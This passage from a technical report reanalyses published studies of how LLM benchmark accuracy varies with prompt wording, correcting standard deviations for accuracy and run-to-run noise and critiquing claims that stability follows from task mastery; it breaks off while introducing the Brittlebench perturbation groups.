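The table shows Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They did not correct for accuracy, so the last two columns are new calculations from their figures, with the standard deviation written as a fraction rather than in points. The first correction divides by √(*A*(1 − *A*)), which is appropriate if the spread comes from independent flips. The second divides by *A*(1 − *A*), which is appropriate if it comes from shared shifts. For Gemma 2, *A*(1 − *A*) is 0.903 × 0.097 = 0.088, which gives 0.0048/√0.088 = 0.016 and 0.0048/0.088 = 0.055.

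| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation (SD) | SD/√(*A*(1 − *A*)) | SD/(*A*(1 − *A*)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 82.8% | 0.94 points | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Ministral | 83.5% | 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2 | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Gemma 2 | 90.3% | 0.48 | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.7% | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.2% | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.100 |

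Before any correction, the proprietary models look steadier, with standard deviations averaging 0.46 points, compared with 0.78 for the open models. Dividing by √(*A*(1 − *A*)) gives both groups an average of 0.022, and their ranges overlap. Dividing by *A*(1 − *A*) instead reverses the order, with every proprietary model higher than every open one. Allowing for guessing among four options changes the values slightly, but the order stays reversed.

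These results give no good reason to think that the more accurate models react less to wording. They also don't establish that those models react more, because that conclusion depends on whether shared shifts cause the spread. A standard deviation estimated from 12 templates has a typical error of about a fifth of its value, so most differences between individual models are unreliable. Even the uncorrected advantage of the proprietary models depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, their standard deviations range from 0.54 to 2.00 points, compared with 0.46 to 1.07 for the open models.

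None of the corrected values is large, which supports Hua and colleagues' main conclusion. If templates shift all items alike, the last column approximates the standard deviation in log-odds. A value of 0.10 then means a typical template changes the odds of a correct answer by about 10 percent. On this benchmark, prompt wording has little effect on total accuracy when answers are scored correctly.

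Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. With a judge, their standard deviations were 1.82 points at 55.9 percent accuracy and 0.98 points at 62.9 percent. Log-likelihood or other rigid scoring had given 14.1 and 3.9 points. Hua and colleagues infer that better scoring, rather than progress between generations, explains most of the reduction. They don't name the benchmark, but the accuracies would fit ARC-Challenge. If so, their table allows a rough comparison with each developer's newer model:

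- From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation falls by 48 percent. The fall is 32 percent after division by √(*A*(1 − *A*)) and 11 percent after division by *A*(1 − *A*), or 29 percent if the second correction also allows for guessing.
- From Mistral 7B to Ministral, the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.98 to 1.05 points, and both corrections make the rise larger.

Sensitivity may therefore have fallen between the two Llama models, though by less than the raw figures suggest. There is no sign of a fall in the Mistral models.

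### Flips hidden by the total

Under human grading, Gemma 2 got the same result with all 12 templates on 43 of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions. The other seven, or 14 percent, flipped at least once. With a sample this small, the true share of questions that flip could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent.

Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and treat each template as a rater. For right-or-wrong results, it directly estimates the within-item correlation, *r*. Gemma 2's kappa on ARC-Challenge was 0.77, so the prompt share of variance in correctness was 0.23, although accuracy varied by only half a point across templates.

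Independent flips can explain this contrast almost entirely. Hua and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but the full ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172. The expected standard deviation from independent flips alone is

√[(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*)/*N*] = √(0.23 × 0.088/1,172) = 0.0042,

or 0.42 points. The observed figure was 0.48 points, and the difference is well within the error of an estimate from 12 templates. Gemma 2's results therefore provide no evidence that some templates worked better than others across the whole test.

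If the 50 questions are representative, about 164 of the 1,172 would flip under at least one template. Any two templates would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.088 = 4.1 percent of questions, or about 48, but their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by only about seven, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. On a test with four times as many similar questions, the typical difference would fall to 0.3 points, even though the model would be no more consistent on any single question.

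For the other six models, the observed standard deviations are 1.3 to 2 times what the formula gives, and a within-item correlation of 0.77 would not produce enough flips to explain them. Those models may have lower correlations, or some templates may help or hurt them on most questions. Human grades for the same questions would show which, but Hua and colleagues collected them for only one model per benchmark.

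One number in their text cannot be right. They report that Gemma 2's accuracy with a judge varied by 0.17, or 17 points, across the same 12 templates that gave a standard deviation of 0.005, or 0.5 points. With a range of 17 points, the standard deviation would be smallest if one template were at each end and the other ten were exactly in the middle, and even then it would be 17/√24 ≈ 3.5 points, seven times the reported value. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, since 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.005 typically span about 0.016, which is close to 0.017.

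The human grades for all six benchmarks show how differently the within-item correlation and the unanimity rate can behave.

| Benchmark | Model | Within-item correlation | Unanimity rate over 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 0.77 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Gemma 2 | 0.73 | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 | 0.67 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.79 | 68% |
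| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.79 | 88% |
| All six together | both | 0.81 | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is hard to reconcile with GPQA, where Gemma 2's result changed under at least one template on almost half of the questions. The share of questions that flipped was 3.4 times as high on GPQA as on ARC-Challenge, but the share of variance due to prompts was only 1.4 times as high (0.33 compared with 0.23). Most of the difference in unanimity therefore probably comes from lower accuracy on GPQA, which is much harder. Similarly, GPT-4.1 mini's correlation was 0.79 on both MATH and SimpleQA, although its unanimity rates were 20 points apart.

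The within-item correlation, too, measures more than the reaction to wording. It is 0.81 for all six benchmarks together, higher than for any one of them. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks increases the variation in difficulty, so flips make up a smaller share of the total variation even though the models answered no question more consistently. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same questions.

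Both measures also ignore changes among wrong answers. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes its own sensitivity index, points out that variation in accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. The omission hardly matters at 96 percent accuracy, but it could matter a great deal on GPQA.

### Run-to-run noise in NVIDIA's results

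Always choosing the most probable token makes a model's answers more repeatable without making the model more certain. Messing notes that this setting conceals how close other tokens came to being chosen. If two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change of wording can change which one the model gives. Random sampling would have shown this instability as variation between runs. Many testers use random sampling, particularly for models that reason at length before answering, but they then need to separate the effects of wording from differences that would occur between runs of the same prompt.

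For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on its open model of the same name, NVIDIA wrote a set of prompts for each benchmark that varied in wording, level of detail, position of the problem and required answer format. It averaged each prompt's accuracy over eight random seeds and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of these averages. On GPQA, the standard deviation was 0.42 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, 0.59 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 1.91 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. NVIDIA concludes that its model is strongly robust to changes in the prompt, because its standard deviation was below 1 point on all four benchmarks tested.

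Averaging over eight seeds reduces run-to-run noise but doesn't remove it. To estimate how much remains, we need to know how much of the variation in correctness comes from chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance of a right-or-wrong answer, *A*(1 − *A*), into two parts:

- *data variance*, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and
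- *prediction variance*, which arises because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Every prompt in NVIDIA's test used the same questions, so only the prediction variance can make the prompt averages differ by chance. Wang also gives a rule for estimating this variance, based on the assumption that each question's chance of success follows a Beta(*A*, 1 − *A*) distribution, which has an average of *A* and puts most questions near 0 or 1. Differences in difficulty then account for half of the total variance of *A*(1 − *A*), and prediction variance accounts for the other half, *A*(1 − *A*)/2.

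For Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA, the calculation is as follows.

1. Its accuracy is 73.0 percent, so *A*(1 − *A*) = 0.197, and the prediction variance is about 0.098 per answer.
2. The test has 198 questions. (NVIDIA doesn't give this number, but two of its other GPQA scores, 65.15 and 69.19 percent, equal 129 and 137 correct answers out of 198.) Eight runs therefore produce 1,584 answers per prompt.
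3. The standard deviation of a prompt average due to noise alone is √(0.098/1,584) = 0.0079, or 0.79 points.

The last column of the table gives this estimate for all three models.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | Reported standard deviation | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.0% | 0.42 points | 0.79 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 73.4% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.5% | 1.91 | 0.80 |

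Noise alone should have produced larger standard deviations than NVIDIA found for Nemotron and Qwen3. Chance may be part of the reason, depending on the number of prompts, which NVIDIA doesn't report. If the true value were 0.79, an estimate of 0.42 or less would occur about one in nine times with five prompts, but only about one in 50 times with ten. The models may also be less noisy than the rule assumes. Wang found that more accurate models' chances of success cluster more strongly near 0 and 1, which reduces run-to-run noise. Either way, the data show no sign of a large prompt effect for these two models, so NVIDIA's description of its own model is fair. But the difference between 0.42 and 0.59 is no reason to consider Nemotron more robust than Qwen3.

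GPT-OSS-20B differs from the other two models because its standard deviation of 1.91 points is larger than run-to-run noise would be expected to produce. That noise would be greatest if every question had the same chance of success, and even then its standard deviation would be only about 1.1 points. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a prompt effect of √(1.91² − 0.80²) = 1.7 points with the rule's estimate of the noise, or √(1.91² − 1.13²) = 1.5 points with the largest possible noise. Accuracy can't explain the difference between the models, because *A*(1 − *A*) is nearly the same for all three.

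MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gives stronger evidence. It has about 12,000 questions, so noise in the prompt averages can't have a standard deviation above about 0.14 points. NVIDIA reports standard deviations across prompts of 1.46 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.41 for Nemotron and 0.31 for Qwen3. Differences in accuracy (75.0, 78.3 and 80.9 percent, respectively) explain only a small part of this gap. Independent flips also contribute little on such a large test, so some prompts must have worked noticeably better than others for GPT-OSS-20B. Since NVIDIA varied the answer format, failures to follow it may be one cause. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B was no more sensitive than Qwen3, with standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.05 points, respectively.

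### Subtracting the noise

A general rule can show whether noise is a serious problem, but it is too crude to correct for it precisely. Wang found that the balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed the same. Testers should therefore measure the noise by running each prompt several times at the settings they use.

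Suppose that a model answers an item correctly in *c* of *R* runs of the same prompt. An unbiased estimate of its run-to-run variance on that item is

*c*(*R* − *c*)/[*R*(*R* − 1)].

Three correct answers out of four, for example, give 3 × 1/(4 × 3) = 0.25, and four out of four give zero. The average over all items and prompts, *W*, is the noise in a single answer. A prompt average covers *N* items and *R* runs, so its noise variance is *W*/(*N* × *R*), and

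variance due to prompts = variance of the prompt averages − *W*/(*N* × *R*).

As an invented example, suppose testers run 500 questions four times under each prompt, the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and *W* is 0.08. The variance of the averages is 0.01² = 0.00010, and the noise variance is 0.08/(500 × 4) = 0.00004. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.00006, or a standard deviation of 0.77 points.

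The *R* − 1 in the formula for a single item matters because dividing by *R*² instead of *R*(*R* − 1) would make the noise estimate 25 percent too low with four runs and 50 percent too low with two. Adding questions doesn't help, because the bias is the same for each one. When Wang estimated the data variance for a comparison of two models from five runs per question, leaving out a similar correction caused typical errors of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

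Noise estimates are also more precise when they come from individual questions rather than from the total scores of repeated runs. Five runs give only five totals, and a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is very imprecise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that estimates from totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from individual questions.

The corrected variance can be negative when the true prompt effect is small. With Wang's rule, Nemotron's corrected variance would be 0.42² − 0.79² = −0.45, which only means that the effect can't be distinguished from zero with these data. Researchers who average results over several models should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

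Repeated runs don't make up for having few prompts. In Messing's formula for the error of a benchmark score, extra runs reduce only run-to-run noise, and the error due to wording shrinks only as testers add prompts. The number of prompts also limits how precisely testers can estimate the standard deviation across prompts. With five prompts, the estimate has a typical error of about 35 percent even if run-to-run noise is zero.

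### When subtraction misleads

Testers can correct flips for noise too, by comparing how often two wordings disagree with how often one wording disagrees with itself. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability *p*₁ under one wording and *p*₂ under another. The two wordings disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), averaged over the two wordings. The difference between these expressions is

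(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The result of the subtraction is correctly zero when wording makes no difference, but it depends strongly on how random the answers are. An item contributes 1 if the model always answers correctly under one wording and never under the other, but only 0.09 if its chance of success falls from 70 to 40 percent between wordings. A noisier model will therefore tend to look more robust.

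Bellibatlu and colleagues found this problem when they had models rate coherence. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time they repeated an instruction, but only 66.8 percent of the time when they reworded it, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating for 67.0 percent of repeated instructions and 61.6 percent of reworded ones, a loss of 5.4 points. DeepSeek was less consistent in both comparisons, yet its corrected score makes it look about six times as robust.

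They therefore don't interpret the corrected score when a judge agrees with itself less than 90 percent of the time. They chose this threshold by judgment, after a faulty setting in a pilot experiment lowered self-agreement to 86.4 percent and hid the entire effect of wording. Including the judges below this threshold reduces the average loss on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points. When models differ greatly in run-to-run noise, it is safer to report agreement across wordings and agreement across repeats separately than to rank the models by the difference.

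## Does stability follow from mastering a task?

Most researchers treat prompt sensitivity as a defect that developers have to remove, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues propose that it mostly disappears without special effort, because a model that has mastered a task answers its questions correctly however they are presented. They conclude that measuring and improving robustness may deserve less emphasis. The correlation behind this advice is strong, but a simulated model that never becomes less sensitive to wording produces almost the same correlation.

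They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45 percent on GPQA to 97 percent on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. Each model answered every item under 24 configurations, which combined

- two phrasings of the prompt,
- two or four worked examples,
- three levels of noise (none, altered spaces, or random characters at both ends), and
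- a sampling temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

The study's main measure of robustness is the unanimity rate, the share of items that get the same answer in all 24 configurations. An item with several different wrong answers doesn't count as unanimous. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in this rate.

### A baseline without hard questions

High accuracy produces some agreement by itself, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared each result with a random baseline. If a model has the same chance *A* of answering correctly under each of the 24 configurations, and the results are independent, it will be right all 24 times with probability *A*^24. That probability is 48 percent when *A* is 0.97 and 0.1 percent when *A* is 0.76.

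Every model did much better than the baseline, by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On the other four datasets, the baseline was practically zero. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take these gaps as evidence of robustness beyond what a high success rate alone would produce.

But the baseline assumes that all items are equally hard, which isn't true of any real test. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 items correctly and tosses a coin on the other 40 each time the configuration changes. Its accuracy is 80 percent, so the baseline is 0.8^24, or about 0.5 percent. Its unanimity rate is about 60 percent, because a coin almost never lands the same way 24 times. The model beats the baseline by more than 59 points, even though its answers to 40 items are completely unstable. A model can therefore beat the baseline simply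 because some items are easier than others.

### Letting difficulty vary

A fairer comparison lets difficulty vary but holds the reaction to wording constant. Research on repeated attempts at the same problem already uses a suitable statistical model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the chances of success on different problems with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits such a curve to each language model's results on 57 problems. The same arithmetic works if configurations replace attempts.

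The curve has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its average, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the accuracy *A*. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives its variance as *A*(1 − *A*)/(*α* + *β* + 1). Dividing this by the total variance of a right-or-wrong result, *A*(1 − *A*), gives the within-item correlation:

*r* = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1).

To hold *r* at 0.5, we set *α* + *β* = 1, so that *α* = *A*. This is also the distribution behind Wang's rule for run-to-run noise. The chance that an item is right under all 24 configurations is then

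*A* × (*A* + 1)/2 × (*A* + 2)/3 × … × (*A* + 23)/24.

The factors rise because each success makes it more likely that the item is easy. At 97 percent accuracy, the first three are 0.97, 0.985 and 0.99, and the product of all 24 is 0.89. Replacing *A* with 1 − *A* gives the chance that the model gets an item wrong every time.

The table applies both calculations to the average accuracy on each dataset. RewardBench asks a model to pick the better of two replies.

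| Dataset | Average accuracy | Right all 24 times, random baseline | Right all 24 times, *r* = 0.5 | Wrong all 24 times, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97% | 48% | 89% | 0.1% |
| BoolQ | 92% | 14% | 74% | 0.4% |
| MMLU | 76% | 0.1% | 38% | 2% |
| RewardBench | 73% | 0.1% | 34% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61% | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| GPQA | 45% | 0% | 9% | 15% |

Unanimity falls from 89 percent to less than 25 percent down the table, although the within-item correlation is the same in every row. Unanimous wrong answers are rare on the easy datasets, but on GPQA they are more common than unanimous right ones. Some of these wrong answers wouldn't count as consistent on a test with several wrong options, because the model might choose a different one each time.

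On IMDB, the nine models' unanimity rates ranged from 81 to 94 percent. Adding the reported 43.4-point advantage to the baseline calculated from each model's accuracy gives an average rate of about 87 percent. The constant-correlation model predicts 88 percent from the same accuracies. Mastery therefore explains none of the unanimity on IMDB beyond what follows from the models making few errors.

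On BoolQ, the observed average was about 78 percent, and the constant-correlation model gives 74. A correlation of nearly 0.6 would close the gap, but the 4-point difference could also be chance, since there were only 100 items and all nine language models shared them. Llama 4 Scout's result does stand out, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues highlight it for beating the baseline by 70.4 points. At Scout's accuracy of 88 percent, the baseline is about 5 percent, so Scout was unanimous on about 75 percent of items. The constant-correlation model gives 64 percent, which reduces the advantage from 70 points to 11.

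The 92.4 percent figure is no harder to reproduce. Applying the constant-correlation model to all 54 accuracies and fitting a straight line to the results gives the following:

- If only unanimously right items count, accuracy explains about 90 percent of the variance in unanimity.
- If unanimously wrong items count as well, it explains about 77 percent.

The appropriate figure lies between these, because some items that are always answered wrong get different wrong answers. We would therefore expect a strong correlation across datasets that range from 45 to 97 percent accuracy, even if models never became less sensitive to wording.

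The harder datasets probably do exceed the model, but not in a way that supports the claim about mastery. In the regression, each extra point of accuracy goes with 1.05 extra points of unanimity. If the line passes close to the averages for IMDB and BoolQ, it gives a unanimity rate of about 64 percent on MMLU, compared with 42 percent from the constant-correlation model. Matching 64 percent would require a within-item correlation of about 0.7. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that correctness was more consistent within items on MMLU, at 76 percent accuracy, than on IMDB, at 97 percent. If indifference to wording came with mastery, the correlation should be higher on the easier dataset. (A lower correlation near the ceiling doesn't prove that the models reacted more strongly there, since the hidden-score calculation described earlier produces a similar decline with no change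 in the reaction.)

The flips in this experiment also had sources other than wording. Every configuration used random sampling, so run-to-run noise probably caused some of them, and others may have come from the change between two and four worked examples. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no single setting explained more than about 0.5 percent of the variance in scores and most settings had no significant effect. But that result concerns average accuracy, in which flips can cancel out.

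### Equal accuracy, different stability

The study contains a clear exception to the rule that stability follows accuracy. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B both scored about 94 percent on BoolQ, but the larger one was consistent on 78 percent of items and the smaller one on 56 percent. With 100 items, chance would rarely produce a gap of 22 points.

At 94 percent accuracy, the constant-correlation model gives a unanimity rate of 80 percent, close to GPT-OSS-120B's result. Matching both models' results exactly requires a within-item correlation of about 0.46 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B. Flips would then account for 54 percent of the variation in correctness for the larger model and 84 percent for the smaller one. Run-to-run noise, rather than a reaction to wording, may explain some of this difference, but accuracy can't explain it.

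The two models scored 82 and 76 percent on MMLU, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a 40 percent difference in robustness. For these accuracies, the constant-correlation model predicts robustness of 51 and 41 percent, a difference of 10 points. If the reported figure is in percentage points, the difference in accuracy accounts for about a quarter of it.

They acknowledge this pair but describe differences between models as modest compared with the overall trend. That is correct in the pooled data, but most of the trend comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. A developer choosing a model for one task compares models on the same dataset, where a variable that explains 92.4 percent of the variance across six datasets may explain much less.

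Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two frontier models when they put meaningless text before questions from MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 without the added text, scoring 80.2 percent compared with 81.2, but it was about twice as stable when the text was added. Its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Among the tenth of questions with the largest losses, the average loss was 10.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 26.2 for GPT-5.4.

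Some of their evidence supports the idea that mastery brings real stability. Adding the text tended to change a model's answers more on questions where the model was unsure without it. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when they measured uncertainty and change on separate sets of answers. But it persisted when they measured the changes in log-odds, so the limited room for change near 0 and 100 percent doesn't fully explain it.

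However, log-odds are hard to estimate when the chance of success is near 0 or 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without it. If the added text lowered the chance of success from 99.9 to 99 percent, the log-odds would fall by 2.3, but all 40 answers would usually still be correct. Some large shifts in log-odds on mastered questions could therefore go unnoticed.

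Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite in support, includes a side experiment in which models reasoned step by step five times and their most frequent answer was used. Among the models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3 percent, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7 percent. Randomness in the reasoning may explain the drop in consistency, but a person who reworded a question would still have seen less stable answers.

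### Stability without mastery

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues look for independent support in *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about tables with six kinds of task in ten datasets. It presents tables in several formats and with small alterations. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average difference between an item's best and worst scores. If answers score 0 or 1, this difference is 1 for an item that flips and 0 for any other, so the robustness score equals the unanimity rate.

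They reproduce the results of 14 models on two of the datasets. On WikiTableQuestions, where scores range from 0.62 to 0.92, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, accuracy ranges from 0.04 to 0.47 and the correlation is −0.11. Only the first dataset shows the relation they describe. They don't report either correlation, and both are new calculations from their tables.

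The smallest Llama 3.1 model had the highest robustness on FinQA (0.63), but this is a floor effect, since its accuracy was only 0.04. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model, came second in robustness with 0.59. Without the small Llama model, the correlation between robustness and accuracy on FinQA rises from −0.11 to 0.61.

The small Llama model's few successes were also highly unstable. If answers scored 0 or 1, its robustness of 0.63 means it got 37 percent of the items right under some configurations and wrong under others. Only 4 percent of its answers were right, so it can't have solved more than 4 percent of the items under every configuration. It came first in robustness because it consistently failed most of the other items.

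*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* provides an even clearer case. Six of its 34 models, including Falcon 7B and two versions of BLOOM, had almost identical scores on every benchmark. They scored 22 percent on ARC-Challenge, 25 on HellaSwag, 23 on MMLU and 27 on OpenBookQA. Unrelated models are unlikely to get matching scores on four tests by coincidence, so all six probably chose the same option number for every question. That would make them perfectly consistent under any paraphrase and help produce the negative correlation between accuracy and consistency among the study's smaller models.

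### Correlations between prompts

Researchers have found similar correlations when comparing prompts instead of datasets. In an early study, *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) gave six models several kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked reasoning and some without. They measured sensitivity by altering the text the models had to classify rather than the wording of the instructions. Their score is the share of a model's answers that differ from its most frequent answer. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.88, and they suggest using sensitivity to estimate accuracy when no correct answers are available.

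That correlation came from answers sampled at random from the more probable tokens. When the models always chose the most probable token, the correlation was only −0.55. Accuracy accounted for 77 percent of the variance in sensitivity with random sampling and 30 percent without it. Random sampling strengthens the correlation because a model that gives two answers similar probabilities will often be wrong and will often change its answer from one run to the next, even if the input stays the same.

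Their results also include a floor effect. On a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense, the small model Flan-T5-770M scored 26 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Adding relevant background facts to the prompt raised its accuracy to 76 percent but also raised its sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.31. Anyone using sensitivity to estimate accuracy would have concluded that the facts made the model worse.

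*Beyond Prompt Engineering* reports the most ambitious correlation of this kind, its scaling law of prompt stability. Xie and colleagues took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and mathematics. A Gemini model rewrote each one in ten ways, using paraphrase, irrelevant context, changes of style, vagueness and typing errors. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100. For every instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. The fitted line was

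mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

with an R² of 0.70, meaning that the standard deviation accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the means.

Both numbers come from the same 11 scores, so a few failures will lower the mean and raise the standard deviation. The table shows how both change as failures become more common, assuming that every successful answer scores 90 and every failed one scores 40.

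| Failures among 11 answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 24.9 |

A straight line fitted to these six invented points has a slope of −0.81 and an R² of 0.80, whichever two scores are chosen. The rows differ only in how often the answer fails, yet the result resembles the scaling law. The relation would be weaker if some instructions received uniformly mediocre answers, and it would reverse if most answers failed, so it reflects the fact that most of Qwen-plus's answers were good.

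One of the paper's counts suggests that severe failures matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues split the 12,000 instructions at the median mean and the median standard deviation, and 3,247 of them, or 27 percent, had high scores and low variation. If the mean and standard deviation were unrelated, this group would contain 25 percent. If a correlation of −0.84 (the negative square root of 0.70) held evenly across normally distributed data, it would contain about 41 percent. The relation must therefore come largely from instructions far from the middle, such as those with a few very bad answers.

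The scoring also causes problems. The judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. These instructions create some variation in scores between answers that are almost equally good. The judge also compared every answer with the original instruction, so if a rewrite made a request vaguer, a reasonable answer to the vaguer request could lose points. Because such a rewrite changes the task, the lower score is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

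### Rewriting prompts to make them stable

Besides measuring the correlation, Xie and colleagues tested changes to the prompts. They built an automated agent that replaces general words with technical terms and adds explicit directions, such as a request for a step-by-step derivation. They compared the original and improved prompts on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. The table gives the judge's scores. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the gain in the mean by the fall in the standard deviation.

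| Task | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain in mean per point of reduced deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 | 1.16 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 | 1.14 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 | 0.93 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 | 1.48 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 | −0.46 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 | −1.30 |

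The gains on the first three tasks are close to the 1.083 in the fitted line, and the gain on logic puzzles is somewhat larger. Fewer failed answers would produce this pattern, so these four results don't show that the improved prompts did anything besides prevent failures.

In health and creative writing, by contrast, the means fell, which left more room below the top of the scale, yet the standard deviations roughly halved. With lower means, a ceiling effect would have raised the deviations slightly. The agent must therefore have made the answers more uniform in quality.

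A second metric, Rouge-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference text, supports this. Average overlap was far from the top of the scale, at only 15 to 19 percent before the rewriting, and it changed little afterward. But its standard deviation fell by 37 to 50 percent on all six tasks.

The experiment therefore partly avoids the problem with the correlation. It gives good evidence that specific instructions make answers more alike, as expected, since they leave the model fewer choices. But it doesn't show that good performance makes answers stable. In creative writing, the more stable answers were 6 points worse on average. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added constraints rule out some excellent answers along with the poor ones. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for medical advice, but it may well not be for a short story.

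### When errors and flips vanish together

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues have a good reply to most of these criticisms. If errors and flips disappear together, the user's problem is solved, whatever the cause. Their main advice to practitioners is that very high accuracy on a task suggests a model is ready to use on it.

For someone who asks each question once, this is largely correct. Accuracy averaged over wordings is the chance that a typical wording gets the right answer, and the unanimity rate adds no information about that chance. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B would serve such a person about equally well on BoolQ, despite the 22-point difference in consistency.

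But the advice requires the model to be accurate on the user's own questions, and a benchmark score may not show whether it is. A model that scores 97 percent on IMDB has mastered typical film reviews, but not necessarily sarcastic ones or reviews of dishwashers. If its accuracy on those is 76 percent, the constant-correlation model predicts that about 60 percent of them will get conflicting results across 24 configurations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only classification tasks and open models, and they caution against generalizing beyond these.

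Some users also need consistency for its own sake. An insurer that sorts claims with a model may have to treat two customers alike if the facts of their claims are the same, even if they describe those facts differently. Models with 97 percent average accuracy on IMDB still gave conflicting labels to between 6 and 19 percent of reviews, depending on the model, so the insurer couldn't predict a model's consistency from its accuracy alone.

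The unanimity rate also helps a user decide how to deal with the remaining errors. Each GPT-OSS model gave 2,400 answers on BoolQ (100 items under 24 configurations), of which about 144 were wrong. If nearly all the unanimous items were right, the smaller model's errors were spread over 44 items, with about three wrong answers in 24 on each on average, and the larger model's over 22 items, with six or seven on each. Asking a question in several ways and taking the most frequent answer would correct most of the smaller model's errors, but probably fewer of the larger model's.

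## Brittlebench: separating hard questions from changed wording

The unanimity rate can't distinguish a model unaffected by wording from one that makes few errors. Brittlebench, a test that Romanou and colleagues built mostly at Meta, comes closer by dividing the variation in a model's results into a part due to hard questions and a part due to changed wording, which gives the prompt share of variance directly. The raw drops in accuracy suggest that frontier models are about as sensitive to wording as smaller ones, while the prompt shares suggest that they are less sensitive. The shares are the better evidence, but much of the difference could come from how the benchmarks were combined to calculate them.

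### The changes and the models

The October 2026 version of the paper covers 15 changes to a prompt, in four groups:

- *word-level changes*, such as typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and missing stop words like "the",
- *padding*, which puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends of the prompt,
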